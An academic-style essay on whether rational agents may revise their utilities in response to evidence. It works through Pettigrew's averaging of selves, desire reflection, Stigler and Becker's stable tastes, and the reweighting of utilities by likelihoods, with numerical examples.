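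In Pettigrew's own career example, only one option changes the agent's values. Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation a utility of 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her utility for police work will rise to 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. With a weight of w on her present utilities and 1 − w on her future ones, conservation scores 5 whatever w is, while police work scores 3w + 10(1 − w). She should therefore join the police if w is below 5/7.

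These results depend heavily on the weights, and it isn't obvious how to choose them. In an earlier paper, Pettigrew considered giving more weight to selves whose values resemble one's present values. This would let a left-wing voter largely ignore the right-wing person she may become. But it would also let someone without children dismiss the values she would have as a parent just because they differ from her current ones, which seems parochial. Past selves raise a further problem. Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in that and now wants to study physics. If invitations to join a band and to study physics arrive on the same day, it is hard to say how much, if at all, her old ambition should count.

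Sarah Moss questioned whether Pettigrew needs any averaging. She objected that an agent's present utilities already reflect everything the agent cares about, including how much she wants to consider her other selves. Pettigrew accepts that this would be correct if utilities only represented preferences. But he thinks they measure real strengths of desire, which change over a lifetime, and he distinguishes these "local" utilities from the ones an agent should use to make decisions.

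Pettigrew's averaging method does not revise utilities in response to the forecast. On his method, a full description of a state includes what the graduate values at forty. When she learns that she will come to care about security, she becomes more confident that she is in a state where this happens. If she keeps the same weights, the averaged utility of each state is the same as before she heard the forecast. The news may well change her choice, but only by changing her probabilities, as when a walker sees dark clouds and decides to take an umbrella.

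### Putting two selves on one scale

A utility function has no natural unit, so the graduate could just as well divide all her later utilities by four. Career A would then be worth 0.5 to her at forty and career B 2.5. These numbers represent the same desires as 2 and 10 did. But the weighted averages are now 0.5 + 7.5w for career A and 2.5 + 1.5w for career B, so career A wins if w is greater than 1/3. With equal weights, career A scores 4.25 and career B 3.25, so she should now become an actor, although neither self's desires have changed.

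The averages are therefore meaningless unless both selves' utilities are on a common scale. Pettigrew compares averaging without one to calculating the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in the northern hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the southern. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare different people's utilities, and Pettigrew considers whether their solutions would work for different selves.

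The economist John Harsanyi proposed one solution. He thought that someone who knows two friends well can judge whether she would rather be one friend with a certain outcome or the other friend with a different outcome, and that a single set of such judgements puts both friends on one scale. A person might compare her present and future selves in the same way. But in the cases that matter most, she would have to imagine having values very unlike her own, and Paul argues that people cannot do this before a transformative experience.

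Another is the zero-one rule, which assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to her best. If the two careers were the only outcomes, the graduate's threshold would be 1/2. But the rule makes utilities depend on which outcomes a person has happened to think of. Pettigrew imagines a man called Michael who keeps thinking of more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and gets utility 0, which raises the utilities of the outcomes between it and his best. His utility for a lemon ice cream therefore rises, even though he doesn't want it any more than before.

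Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard methods works for different selves, but that a similar method, which he calls the Matching Intervals Solution, does. It lines up two scales using the parts that correspond. Suppose the graduate's attitudes to illness stay the same while her attitudes to work change. On her present scale, a chronic illness is at 0, a mild one at 10 and good health at 20. On her later scale, they are at 0, 40 and 80. If she cares about her health as much at forty as she does now, the later numbers are four times too large. Dividing them by four corrects this and gives her a threshold of 1/3.

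This method seems reasonable for someone who changes her mind about careers and little else. But it assumes that if her other desires stay in the same proportions, they also stay equally strong. That assumption can fail, because a person who came to care half as much about everything would have the same proportions as before. Her willingness to gamble would not reveal the change either, since it depends only on how her desires compare with one another. Pettigrew can reply that strong desires also produce strong hopes and disappointments, which provide some independent evidence of their strength. The method is least secure when a transformation leaves hardly any of the old values to serve as a standard.

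### Desire reflection

Averaging leaves the present self with a say in the decision. A more demanding principle would have her bring her desires into line with the ones she expects to have. Its model is a principle about belief that Bas van Fraassen proposed, usually called the reflection principle. It requires a person's credence in X to equal the average of the credences she might have in X later, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

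P₁(X) = E₁(P₂(X)).

If a person is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident now. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow, she should be 65% confident now.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, states the parallel principle for desires:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)).

Arntzenius calls this principle Desire Reflection and presents it as an instance of a maxim he takes from an Edith Piaf song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He also points out that a merchant might be able to make money from someone who violates the principle. The graduate violates it because she now prefers career A and is certain that she will prefer career B. Arntzenius allows for doubts about comparing desires across time by requiring only that the equation be true on some permissible choice of scales.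 That doesn't help her, because no change of scale can reverse the order of two careers. To comply, she would have to adopt her later ranking now.

The equation needs amending before it can serve as a test of rational desire. Schwarz gives a counterexample in a blog post, *Desire Reflection*. For $1, Mary can buy a ticket that gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her a 0.0001 chance of winning. If utility is measured in dollars, the desirability of not buying is only 0.10, so she buys the ticket. Later she learns whether she has won, but by then she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she has won or lost, she will hope she didn't buy one, because she would then be a dollar better off. At the outset she is confident that she will buy, and so expects to have about a 50% chance of winning, which makes the expected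 later desirability of not buying about 500. This is far from 0.10, even though Mary has made no mistake and her utilities haven't changed.

The equation fails for Mary because it uses her overall probability of winning, about one half, whereas the present desirability of not buying a ticket depends on her probability of winning if she doesn't buy one. Schwarz prefers a version closer to van Fraassen's original formulation. It requires an agent to desire X to degree x now, on the supposition that she will later desire X to that degree. Mary satisfies this version, because she can go without a ticket and later give that a desirability of 1,000 only if she wins without one. The amendment makes no difference to the graduate, who is already certain what she will want.

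### Tastes, cravings and ideals

Desire reflection handles maturing tastes well. Arntzenius points out that someone can prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow without violating the principle. It rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. This is the right verdict, but it requires no more utility revision than the ice cream example did.

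Pettigrew describes a harder case, in which Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would meet the standards she has now but not the higher ones she would have by then. So if she writes it, she will wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Whether she should defer to the higher standards seems to depend on how she would acquire them. Writing might teach her to notice clumsy dialogue that she can't hear now, in which case her later self would know something about the book that she doesn't. If it would only make her harder to please, her later disappointment counts against writing the book but doesn't give her a reason to think less of it now.

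Addiction is a clearer counterexample. Suppose a patient knows that a course of painkillers will leave her craving the drug for months. Desire reflection implies that she should want the drug now as much as she will then. She does have a reason to arrange treatment for her withdrawal, since withdrawal is painful and she already dislikes pain. But that reason comes from her current utilities and doesn't require her to want the drug for its own sake.

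Brainwashing shows that the principle can't be repaired by deferring only to later desires that one will be glad to have. A recruit to a cult may know that within a year she will value obedience to its leader above everything else and be grateful for the change. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices by the way options are presented. One might test whether a nudge is legitimate by asking whether the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that if the nudge leads to a personally transformative experience, she may approve only because it has changed her values. The recruit's future gratitude is likewise poor evidence, because it comes from the process whose value is in question.

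A related proposal lets people's desires about their own desires settle the matter. Pettigrew thinks this works for someone like Giang, who values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and who could become less solemn by spending time with a light-hearted friend. In other cases, the higher-order desires change along with the rest. After having a child, a woman may begin both to value family above friends and to be pleased that she does. Pettigrew also sees no general reason why higher-order desires should always prevail when they conflict with lower-order ones.

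The best-known case of someone who resists his later desires comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He has socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. If he is sure he will want to keep the land, desire reflection requires him to want to keep it now. Averaging might also favour keeping it, if he gives enough weight to his desires in middle age.

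Many readers side with the young man, but that doesn't show that present desires always take priority. A selfish young nobleman who fears he will grow generous might tie up his estate so that he can never give any of it away. His case has the same structure, but he gets much less sympathy. People's verdicts seem to depend more on which desires they think are better than on which come first.

In a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew tried to capture this by dividing values into kinds. Someone who loves water parks but knows that he won't in twenty years should not pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for one. When he chooses between a lifelong friendship and a dream job abroad, both his present and his future attitudes seem to matter. If he is on the left but expects to drift to the right, and can decide now what his country's immigration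 policy will be in twenty years, he should choose by his present views, because he thinks his later ones will be wrong. Pettigrew explained that people value a pleasure only while it is happening, so he counted each pleasure by the person's attitude when it occurs. He thought people value a friendship as part of their whole life, so he added up attitudes to friendships and careers over all the moments from now on. And he thought people regard a moral view as correct or incorrect, so he counted only present moral opinions.

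This gives sensible results in his three examples, but the result for the nobleman depends on how his choice is classified. If giving away the land is a moral matter, only the young man's opinion counts, but if it is a choice about how to live, the older man's attitude also counts, and possibly for more, since he will hold it for longer.

### Better informed desires

The reflection principle for belief has counterexamples too. Suppose someone has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space. He should not become confident of it now. Pettigrew considers restricting the principle to later credences that are rational and that develop from the present ones by a rational process, which would exclude credences caused by the mushrooms.

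The same restriction is much harder to apply to desires. Everyone agrees that taking mushrooms is a bad way to learn one's location, but a follower of Hume will deny that an ultimate desire can be acquired rationally or irrationally. One needs a standard for judging changes in desire to say that addiction corrupts desires while parenthood develops them. The argument for utility revision was supposed to establish whether there is such a standard.

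Even if a person knows that a future attitude will be rational, that is not enough reason to defer to it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person's evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. He starts at 0.45 and knows that over the next two hours he will drift up to 0.46 without learning anything. Both credences are reasonable, and he has no reason to adopt the later one in advance. Similarly, Franklin prefers to leave part of his pension to health charities and knows that by the time he retires he will prefer educational ones. He regards both preferences as reasonable, and it is hard to see why he should defer to the later one now.

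Deborah's case makes the same point with more at stake. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she avoids that risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love the child too much to exchange them for any other. That later preference gives her no reason to want to conceive now, even though it would be neither irrational nor corrupt.

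These cases suggest that people should defer to later desires only when those desires are better informed. Arntzenius defends roughly this principle as Weak Desire Reflection, according to which conditionalizing on evidence should never be enough by itself to violate desire reflection. Mary's case suggests that this principle needs the same amendment as the full one. In support of it, Arntzenius describes a friend who starts with your credences and utilities and then learns something he is not allowed to tell you. He can only advise you how to act, and you should surely follow his advice. A future self who differs from you only in having more information deserves the same trust.

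The argument is persuasive because the friend shares the graduate's utilities. If he cared only about security, she would learn little from his recommendation of the civil service about which career is better by her own values. When the utilities are the same, deferring doesn't require revising them. By trusting a later self who has conditionalized on more evidence, the present self benefits from evidence she hasn't seen, and only the desirability of her options changes.

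When a later desire seems better informed, one can therefore ask what the present self would want if she had the same information. Perhaps the graduate will care more about security at forty because she will have found out how long actors go without work and how miserable it makes them. If she learned this today, she might already prefer the civil service, and the disagreement between her two selves would be a difference in belief. But suppose she learned everything her later self will know and still preferred the stage. Then her later self would not be better informed about anything relevant to the choice, and deferring to her would mean deferring to a later desire simply because it is later.

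Someone could avoid this dilemma by holding that the older woman may know more about what is valuable. Pettigrew examines a view on which a person's utilities are her estimates of how good things objectively are. Effie, who is twenty, thinks it equally likely that life as a soldier has an objective value of 9 or of 1, so she gives it a utility of 5. By thirty she will be 90% confident of one value or the other, and her utility will be 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these are equally likely, and their average is her current utility of 5, so she satisfies desire reflection. On this view, deferring to later desires about ultimate ends makes sense, but only because those desires depend on beliefs about value. Pettigrew rejects the view because it requires there to be a fact about exactly how much better studying physics is than playing in a band.

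Without such facts, Pettigrew sees a difference between credences and utilities. Everyone's credences have the same goal, which is to match the truth. If someone deciding for a group that shares her utilities takes account of everyone else's credences and then uses her own, nobody can complain of unfairness. But if the members want different things and she uses only her own utilities, they can complain, however carefully she has listened to them. Pettigrew thinks that a person's future selves can complain in the same way, which is why he averages utilities over time but uses only present credences. The graduate therefore has a reason to give some weight to her later self, who will have to live with the career. But fairness doesn't require her to share the older woman's love of security, just as parents can let their child choose a water park for the holiday without coming to want to go there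 themselves.

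## Whether apparent changes of utility are changes of belief

Pettigrew's fine-graining treats the diner who found that she liked durian as having gained a new belief, not changed a utility. Perhaps every apparent change of utility can be treated this way, even that of a businessman who gives away his fortune after surviving a plane crash and seems to have changed his ultimate values. There would then be no changes of utility for evidence to justify.

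Dietrich and List describe the general strategy, which is to specify outcomes finely enough that the agent's preferences over them stay fixed, and to treat each of her original options as a lottery over these outcomes. Whenever her preference between two options changes, the explanation is that new information has changed the odds.

A single apparent change of utility can always be represented mathematically as a change of belief. Suppose the businessman valued keeping his fortune at 10 and giving it away at 2, and the crash reversed these values. Let H be a proposition that he thought 50% likely before the crash and then learned was true.

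| | Utility if H is true | Utility if H is false | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fortune | 2 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Give it away | 10 | −6 | 2 | 10 |

If H had probability p and an option's value went from a to b, one sets the option's utility to b if H is true and to (a − p × b) / (1 − p) if H is false. This works for any number of options, as long as p is neither 0 nor 1.

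H is hard to specify. It has to be something the businessman cared about this much and could have learned from a crash, such as that he had less time left than he thought. The table may explain his change of heart if he did learn something like that, but it only redescribes the change if nobody can say what he learned.

### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the boldest version of the strategy. Their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that an argument is over once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker proposed instead that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, so there is no more point in arguing about them than about the Rocky Mountains. They wanted economists to explain changes in behaviour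 by looking for changes in prices or incomes.

In their theory, people do not ultimately want the goods they buy. They want what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as the appreciation of music, which each household produces for itself. The household maximizes

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ),

where the amount of each commodity Zᵢ depends on the market goods, time and skill that go into it. Each commodity has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce a little more. Someone who hears a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour of listening gives her more of what she wants and the shadow price falls. She consumes more music appreciation although U has not changed.

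Experience has the opposite effect with heroin. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it now makes it more expensive to produce later. Suppose a new user gets one unit of euphoria from each dose and takes ten doses a week. A year later, each unit takes two doses. If he cuts back only to eight units, he needs sixteen doses, so he uses more heroin and gets less euphoria. If he cuts back to four units, he needs only eight doses, so he uses less heroin than before. His use grows only if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls little when the price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes addiction and not the other way round. They also infer that a rise in the price of heroin would have relatively little effect on addicts' use.

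This explanation doesn't require the heroin user to learn anything, only that a dose does less for him than it used to. Stigler and Becker keep his utilities fixed by finding a change in his circumstances, so the case does not show that apparent changes of utility are changes of belief. Their treatment of advertising comes closer to showing this. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new wants. Stigler and Becker reply that an advertisement makes consumers believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of something they already wanted.

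Fashion involves both kinds of change. A man who wore wide shoulder pads in 1985 would refuse to wear them in 1995, though the jacket looks the same. On Stigler and Becker's account, he wanted social distinction all along, and getting it requires "a subtle prediction of what will be approved novelty". Suppose distinction is worth 10 to him and the lack of it 0, and that a plain jacket always gives him a 50% chance of it. If the chance that wide shoulders will bring him distinction falls from 90% to 10%, the expected utility of wearing them falls from 9 to 1, while that of the plain jacket stays at 5.

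His beliefs change partly because the world does. Stigler and Becker write a person's distinction as R = D + h, where D comes from his social environment and h from his own efforts. When other people dress better, D falls, and he has to do more to keep the same distinction. This explains why people feel forced to follow fashions. The theory also explains why there are fashions in clothes but not in automobile pistons, which nobody sees, and why there is more fashion in furniture than in housing, which lasts longer. It explains less well why the old jacket now looks ridiculous to him even when he tries it on alone.

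Stigler and Becker admit that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. An economist could accept it as a working method while believing that heroin really changes what people want. The method has had lasting influence. In *What to Do about Preference Change?*, Hargreaves Heap (2024) complains that economics has largely ignored preference change, even though it creates problems for explanation and prescription.

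### Attitudes to ten million outcomes

Dietrich and List object that the strategy requires the agent to have beliefs and preferences about many more things. With ten options and twenty yes-or-no features that might matter, there are more than ten million fine-grained outcomes. Keeping preferences fixed simplifies the theory, but it implies that the agent's mind is implausibly complex.

The best reply is that people can have attitudes to outcomes they have never considered. Someone who judges cars by price, comfort and safety has a preference between almost any two cars, even ones nobody has built. Dietrich and List rely on something similar in their own model, where the agent's ranking of combinations of features stays the same whichever features motivate her. In one of their examples, she ranks a healthy, sweet cake first, one that is only healthy second, and one that is only sweet third.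 While only sweetness motivates her, she chooses the third cake over the second. When health begins to motivate her too, she reverses that choice. With twenty features, her ranking could cover more than a million combinations, and Dietrich and List allow that it may consist of dispositions she is not aware of. The number of outcomes therefore can't be a decisive objection to their opponents.

A better objection is that the agent may not have learned anything relevant. Dietrich and List point out that drivers who lost interest in SUVs had known all along how much fuel these cars used, and the cars were as comfortable as ever. A defender of fixed preferences can suggest that the drivers learned how much harm the emissions do, or that their neighbours had begun to disapprove. These are reasonable hypotheses that one could check by asking the drivers. But if a driver had learned nothing of the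 kind, the defender would have to make up a new belief to explain why she lost interest.

### Fitting the changes to Bayesian learning

If every change of preference comes from learning, every change must obey the rules for learning, and Dietrich and List argue that many do not. Conditionalization cannot raise a credence from zero, so the agent must already have given some credence to every outcome she later takes seriously. It also never restores a possibility that she has ruled out, which makes it hard to explain people whose preferences keep switching back and forth. An agent with fixed utilities should also not want to restrict her later self's choices.

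The problem of zero credences arose earlier with tastes nobody could have conceived of. Steele and Stefánsson's catch-all helps with it, but their account goes beyond plain conditionalization. Switching back and forth is less of a problem than it seems, because evidence can raise a credence and later lower it without ruling anything out. The walker's credence in rain might rise from 0.2 to 0.4 when she sees dark clouds and fall to 0.1 when she hears the forecast. Also, "wide shoulders are in fashion in 1985" and "wide shoulders are in fashion in 2005" are different propositions, so someone can believe both and reject the one about 1995.

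The hardest case for fixed utilities is a man fighting an alcohol addiction who refuses to enter a bar. Before going in, he assigns a utility of 5 to staying out, 7 to drinking soda with his friends and 0 to getting drunk. If he expected to keep these utilities, he would go in and order soda. He stays out because he expects that seeing wine would make him prefer getting drunk.

A defender can still explain this with finer outcomes. Soda without a craving is worth 7 to him, but in the bar he would have soda with a craving, which is worth −1. So he stays out, and if he did go in he would drink, because drinking is worth 0. Both accounts predict the same behaviour. To tell them apart, suppose a friend drags him inside and then offers him a taxi home. If his utilities are fixed and an evening at home is still worth 5, he should accept. If the wine has changed his values, he may well refuse. If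 he does, the defender can say that being at home is worse with a craving than without one. That may be true, but the defender is now adjusting the utilities after each choice to fit it.

### Ad hoc assumptions and known causes

Stigler and Becker likewise complain that their opponents can explain any behaviour by saying that tastes have changed, whereas explanations in terms of prices must be consistent with the law that people buy less of something when it costs more. In *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley replies that the beliefs one has to attribute to people to keep their tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc and no better supported by evidence.

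The fairest response to Bradley is to judge the explanations one by one. The heroin theory includes a claim about the effects of price that could be false, so it does more than relabel the change. The explanation of the businessman's case leaves H unspecified and includes no such claim. Even the better explanations depend on how a household turns goods into commodities, which is very difficult to determine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Stigler and Becker also leave open why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

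Sometimes a known cause gives us independent reason to think that a fundamental preference has changed. Heroin, brain damage and lack of sleep all interfere with the normal working of the brain. Pregnancy and growing up also affect the brain, even in healthy people. If preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if none of these ever changed a fundamental preference.

A defender of fixed tastes can answer that a change in the brain may alter what an experience is like without altering how much the person values experiences of that kind. For example, a pregnant woman who can no longer stand coffee may always have disliked drinks that taste disgusting, and coffee now tastes that way to her. Tolerance to heroin is also a bodily change, and it fits Stigler and Becker's theory well. The answer is less convincing for a child who does not care what strangers think of her at seven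 but cares about little else at fourteen. It is reasonable to accept that fundamental preferences sometimes change. But growing up causes new preferences rather than providing evidence for them, so such changes do not support revising utilities in response to evidence.

### The bereavement letter

In a more promising case, information causes the change. An outgoing man reads in a letter that someone he loved has died, and over the following weeks he loses his taste for company. The news has changed his preferences, but it could have done so in several ways.

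Perhaps he went to parties mainly to see the person who died, and now knows she will not be there. Or he may expect to be miserable at them and to make the other guests uncomfortable. In either case his new preference is derived, and he could give the news as his reason for staying at home. The letter, like the news about the winning lottery ticket, changes a preference by changing beliefs.

But suppose he enjoyed company for its own sake, and the person who died lived abroad and had never met his friends. The letter then contains no information about what his evenings with them will be like. He just stops caring about those evenings. The news caused this change without justifying it. The content mattered, since a letter about a gas bill would not have had this effect, but it mattered because it shocked him, not because it gave him a reason to prefer being alone.

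An agent who conditionalizes and keeps her utilities satisfies the formula Des_new(A) = Des_old(A and E), which makes the difference more precise. Suppose the man valued an evening in company at 8 before the letter and values it at 1 now. If he would already have valued it at 1 on the supposition that this person had died, the letter has only told him that he is in that situation. If he would have valued it at 9 on that supposition, because he thought he would need his friends around him, the change does not fit the formula. But E may include more than the news in the letter, since grief may also have taught him how tiring conversation is for a mourner. If this accounts for the whole drop from 9 to 1, only his beliefs have changed. If he knew it all along, or it accounts for only part of the drop, his utilities have changed too.

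The letter's effect on the man is not evidence against Hume. Someone might object that indifference to parties is a fitting response to a death, whatever the mourner wanted before, so the letter justified his new preference as well as causing it. But this objection assumes that facts can give people reasons for their ultimate desires, which a follower of Hume denies.

### Preferences that nothing could change

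The economist Ken Binmore has a stricter notion of a basic preference. He calls a preference intrinsic if nothing the agent could learn would change it. This goes with his Aesop principle, that an agent's preferences, beliefs and view of what is feasible should all be independent of one another. The fox in Aesop's fable breaks this principle by deciding that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, doubts that people have any intrinsic preferences. They want to be rich, attractive and healthy in most circumstances, but not if this would make others envious enough to kill them. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, since people would lose it if they learned that the chocolate was poisoned.

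If we describe the outcomes more finely, we can treat these examples as changes of belief. "Rich and safe" and "rich and murdered" are different outcomes, and someone who learns that her neighbour is murderous changes only her belief about which to expect. But to protect a preference from everything she might learn, we have to keep adding detail until each outcome is a complete description of the world, and nobody has ever compared two such descriptions. Intrinsic preferences may therefore exist only as dispositions, unlike the ordinary likes and dislikes that Binmore's definition seems to describe.

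The definition is also ambiguous, as the letter shows. It could mean that no news could cause an intrinsic preference to change, in which case there are probably no intrinsic preferences, because terrible news can destroy a love of almost anything. Or it could mean that no news could justify the change, in which case some of the mourner's preferences may have been intrinsic even though he lost them.

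One could take Bradley's doubt further and deny that there are fundamental preferences, so that every preference rests on others. Since a human mind can store only a limited number of preferences, the reasons would eventually have to be circular, and it would be odd to prefer philosophy to finance because one prefers thought to money, and to prefer thought to money because one prefers philosophy to finance. Many preferences also seem not to rest on any others, such as liking the smell of old books better than Chanel No. 5. But the dispute about utility revision would survive even if there were no fundamental preferences. One could still ask whether a change in someone's attitudes began with a belief or with a desire, and Bradley allows for both. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) models preference change on Jeffrey's account of belief change and does not treat it as a mechanical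 product of intrinsic desires and information.

### What would tell the two descriptions apart

When a person changes once, we can't tell from her choices whether a belief or a utility has changed, because one can always construct a table like the businessman's. We can learn more from a longer record of choices. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2022) gives conditions under which a series of choices could come from someone who deliberately changes which attributes matter to her. Its example is an employer who chooses among candidates by education, experience and gender, then decides to stop discriminating. To satisfy the conditions, she must become indifferent between all candidates who differ only in gender, not just between one pair. She also can't start discriminating again unless her attitude to some other attribute has changed in the meantime.

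The first of these requirements doesn't distinguish a change of values from a change of belief. An employer who had thought men were better workers, and then learned they were not, would also become indifferent between the same candidates. The ban on going back is more useful. An employer who follows the evidence might stop favouring men after reading one study and start again after reading another, without changing her attitude to education or experience. Going back counts against a deliberate change of values, but either explanation is still possible if she doesn't.

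Dietrich and List show how to redescribe their model so that preferences stay fixed and only the agent's perception of her options changes. They conclude that psychology may have to decide between the two versions. One way to get psychological evidence is to ask the employer, while she still favours men, whom she would choose if she were certain that men and women worked equally well. If she would be indifferent, a change of belief can explain why she later stops discriminating. If she would still choose the man, but later stops discriminating after learning only that they work equally well, her utilities have changed. Her answer has to express what she wants now on that supposition, not predict what she would come to want, because even someone whose utilities are about to change could correctly predict her later indifference.

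Another test is to retract the information. If the mourner's letter turns out to be a mistake, his love of parties will probably return, but this proves little, since relief could restore a preference that shock had destroyed. A preference that outlasts the belief that was supposed to support it is more informative. Boissonnet and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrera and others in which false claims about the European refugee crisis increased people's intention to vote for far-right politicians, even when fact-checking may have kept their factual beliefs unchanged. The experimenters attributed this to the claims making migration more prominent in voters' minds. A defender of fixed utilities could suggest that the voters had learned something else, such as how many other people worry about migration. Researchers could test that by correcting this belief as well. If the new preference remained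 after they had corrected every belief that anyone could identify, a change in utility would be a simpler explanation than an unidentified belief.

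## Putting the evidence into the utilities instead of the probabilities

Stigler and Becker tried to explain apparent changes of taste without supposing that anyone's tastes had changed. One can also do the reverse and replace a change of belief with a change of utility. An agent who hears a weather forecast can keep her old probabilities, adjust the values she gives to the outcomes, and make the same choices as someone who conditionalizes. This algebraic equivalence underlies Vassend's observation that the formal theory allows either response to evidence.

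Write U(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that act a has in state s, and suppose that the agent's choice has no influence on which state is actual. After learning E, a conditionalizer ranks her acts by

Σ P(s given E) × U(a, s).

By Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(s given E) equals P(s) × P(E given s) / P(E). Substituting this into the sum gives

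Σ P(s given E) × U(a, s) = (1 / P(E)) × Σ P(s) × [P(E given s) × U(a, s)].

P(E) is the same positive number for every act, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. The agent can therefore keep her prior probabilities P(s) and rank the acts by expected utility after multiplying each utility U(a, s) by P(E given s), the likelihood of the evidence in that state. I call this reweighting.

Suppose a walker thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking her umbrella is worth 6 either way, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Taking it has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it has 5, so she plans to take it. Then she hears a forecast of clear weather, which has a likelihood of 0.2 if it will rain and 0.8 if it will stay dry.

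| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If she conditionalizes:** probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| **If she reweights:** probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the umbrella | 1.2 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 8 | 4 |

She leaves the umbrella at home either way. The expected utilities of 3 and 4 are half of 6 and 8 because P(E) is 0.5.

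### A second piece of evidence

On her way out, the walker notices that the barometer has fallen. A fall has a likelihood of 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't, whatever the forecast was. If she conditionalizes, her credence in rain rises from 0.2 to about 0.43, and leaving the umbrella is worth 5.7, so she goes back for it. If she reweights, she multiplies the utilities in the table by the new likelihoods. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.84 and leaving it 0.8, so she also goes back for it. She could get the two pieces of evidence in either order, because multiplying by the likelihoods in either order gives the same result.

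The reweighter has to be more careful if the second piece of evidence depends on the first. Suppose she reads a newspaper that copies the forecast she has already heard. A conditionalizer's current credences take the original forecast into account, so she is certain that the copy will agree with it whatever the weather, and she learns nothing from it. The reweighter still has the credences she had before either forecast. By those credences, the copy has a likelihood of 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in dry weather, and if she multiplies her utilities by these numbers, she counts one forecast twice. To avoid this, she has to remember the first forecast and work out how likely the copy is given both that forecast and the weather.

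Alternatively, she can describe the states in more detail, so that each one specifies which forecasts she gets. Every likelihood is then 1 or 0, and multiplying by it twice is the same as multiplying by it once. But this version of reweighting is a strange way to respond to a forecast. After hearing a forecast of clear weather, she still thinks it 50% likely that she didn't hear one, and only stops caring about what happens in the states where she didn't.

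Reweighting also has to cover every option. A comment on the forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes a company founder who would feel better believing in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in a 10% chance of making $9 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion on both beliefs. Then evidence arrives that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail. The realistic probability rises from 10% to about 18%, which raises the expected profit to $1.64 billion. The comforting probability rises only from 90% to about 95%, which raises it to $0.95 billion. If someone now offers $1.2 billion for the idea, the founder should refuse, but will accept if they hold the comforting belief.

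The founder's mistake was to change the value of success without changing the value of a sale. The founder multiplied the probability of success by nine, and so should have divided the value of every outcome in that state by nine, including the $1.2 billion from a sale. The probability of failure fell from 90% to 10%, so the value of every outcome in that state should have been multiplied by nine. After the evidence, and leaving out the common factor, going ahead would score 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Selling would score 2 × 0.9 × 0.133 + 0.1 × 10.8 = 1.32, so the founder would rightly refuse to sell.

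### When the choice affects the state

The derivation assumed that the agent's choice has no influence on the state. Suppose instead that a student is deciding whether to revise for an exam, and that the states are passing and failing. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she revises and a 50% chance if she doesn't. She then learns that the exam is hard, which she had thought 50% likely whatever she did. On a hard exam, her chance of passing is 80% with revision and 10% without.

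The likelihood of a hard exam, given that she revises and passes, is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.9, or about 0.44. Given that she passes without revising, it is (0.5 × 0.1) / 0.5, or 0.1. To make the same choice as a conditionalizer, she would have to multiply the value of passing by 0.44 if she has revised and by 0.1 if she hasn't, so a single multiplier for each state is no longer enough. She can avoid this problem by choosing states that don't depend on whether she revises, such as "the exam is hard" and "the exam is easy".

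A further problem arises when an act is itself evidence about E. The general formula is

Σ P(s given a and E) × U(a, s) = (1 / P(E given a)) × Σ P(s given a) × [P(E given s and a) × U(a, s)].

The factor in front now varies from one act to another, so the agent can't ignore it. Suppose one act is worth 6 and another 4 in every state, but E has a probability of 0.2 given the better act and 0.8 given the worse one. Without the factor, the better act scores 1.2 and the worse one 3.2. The zero point of the utilities is arbitrary, so subtracting 5 from all of them shouldn't change which act ranks higher. But the scores become 0.2 and −0.8, and the better act now ranks higher, so scores without the factor can't guide action.

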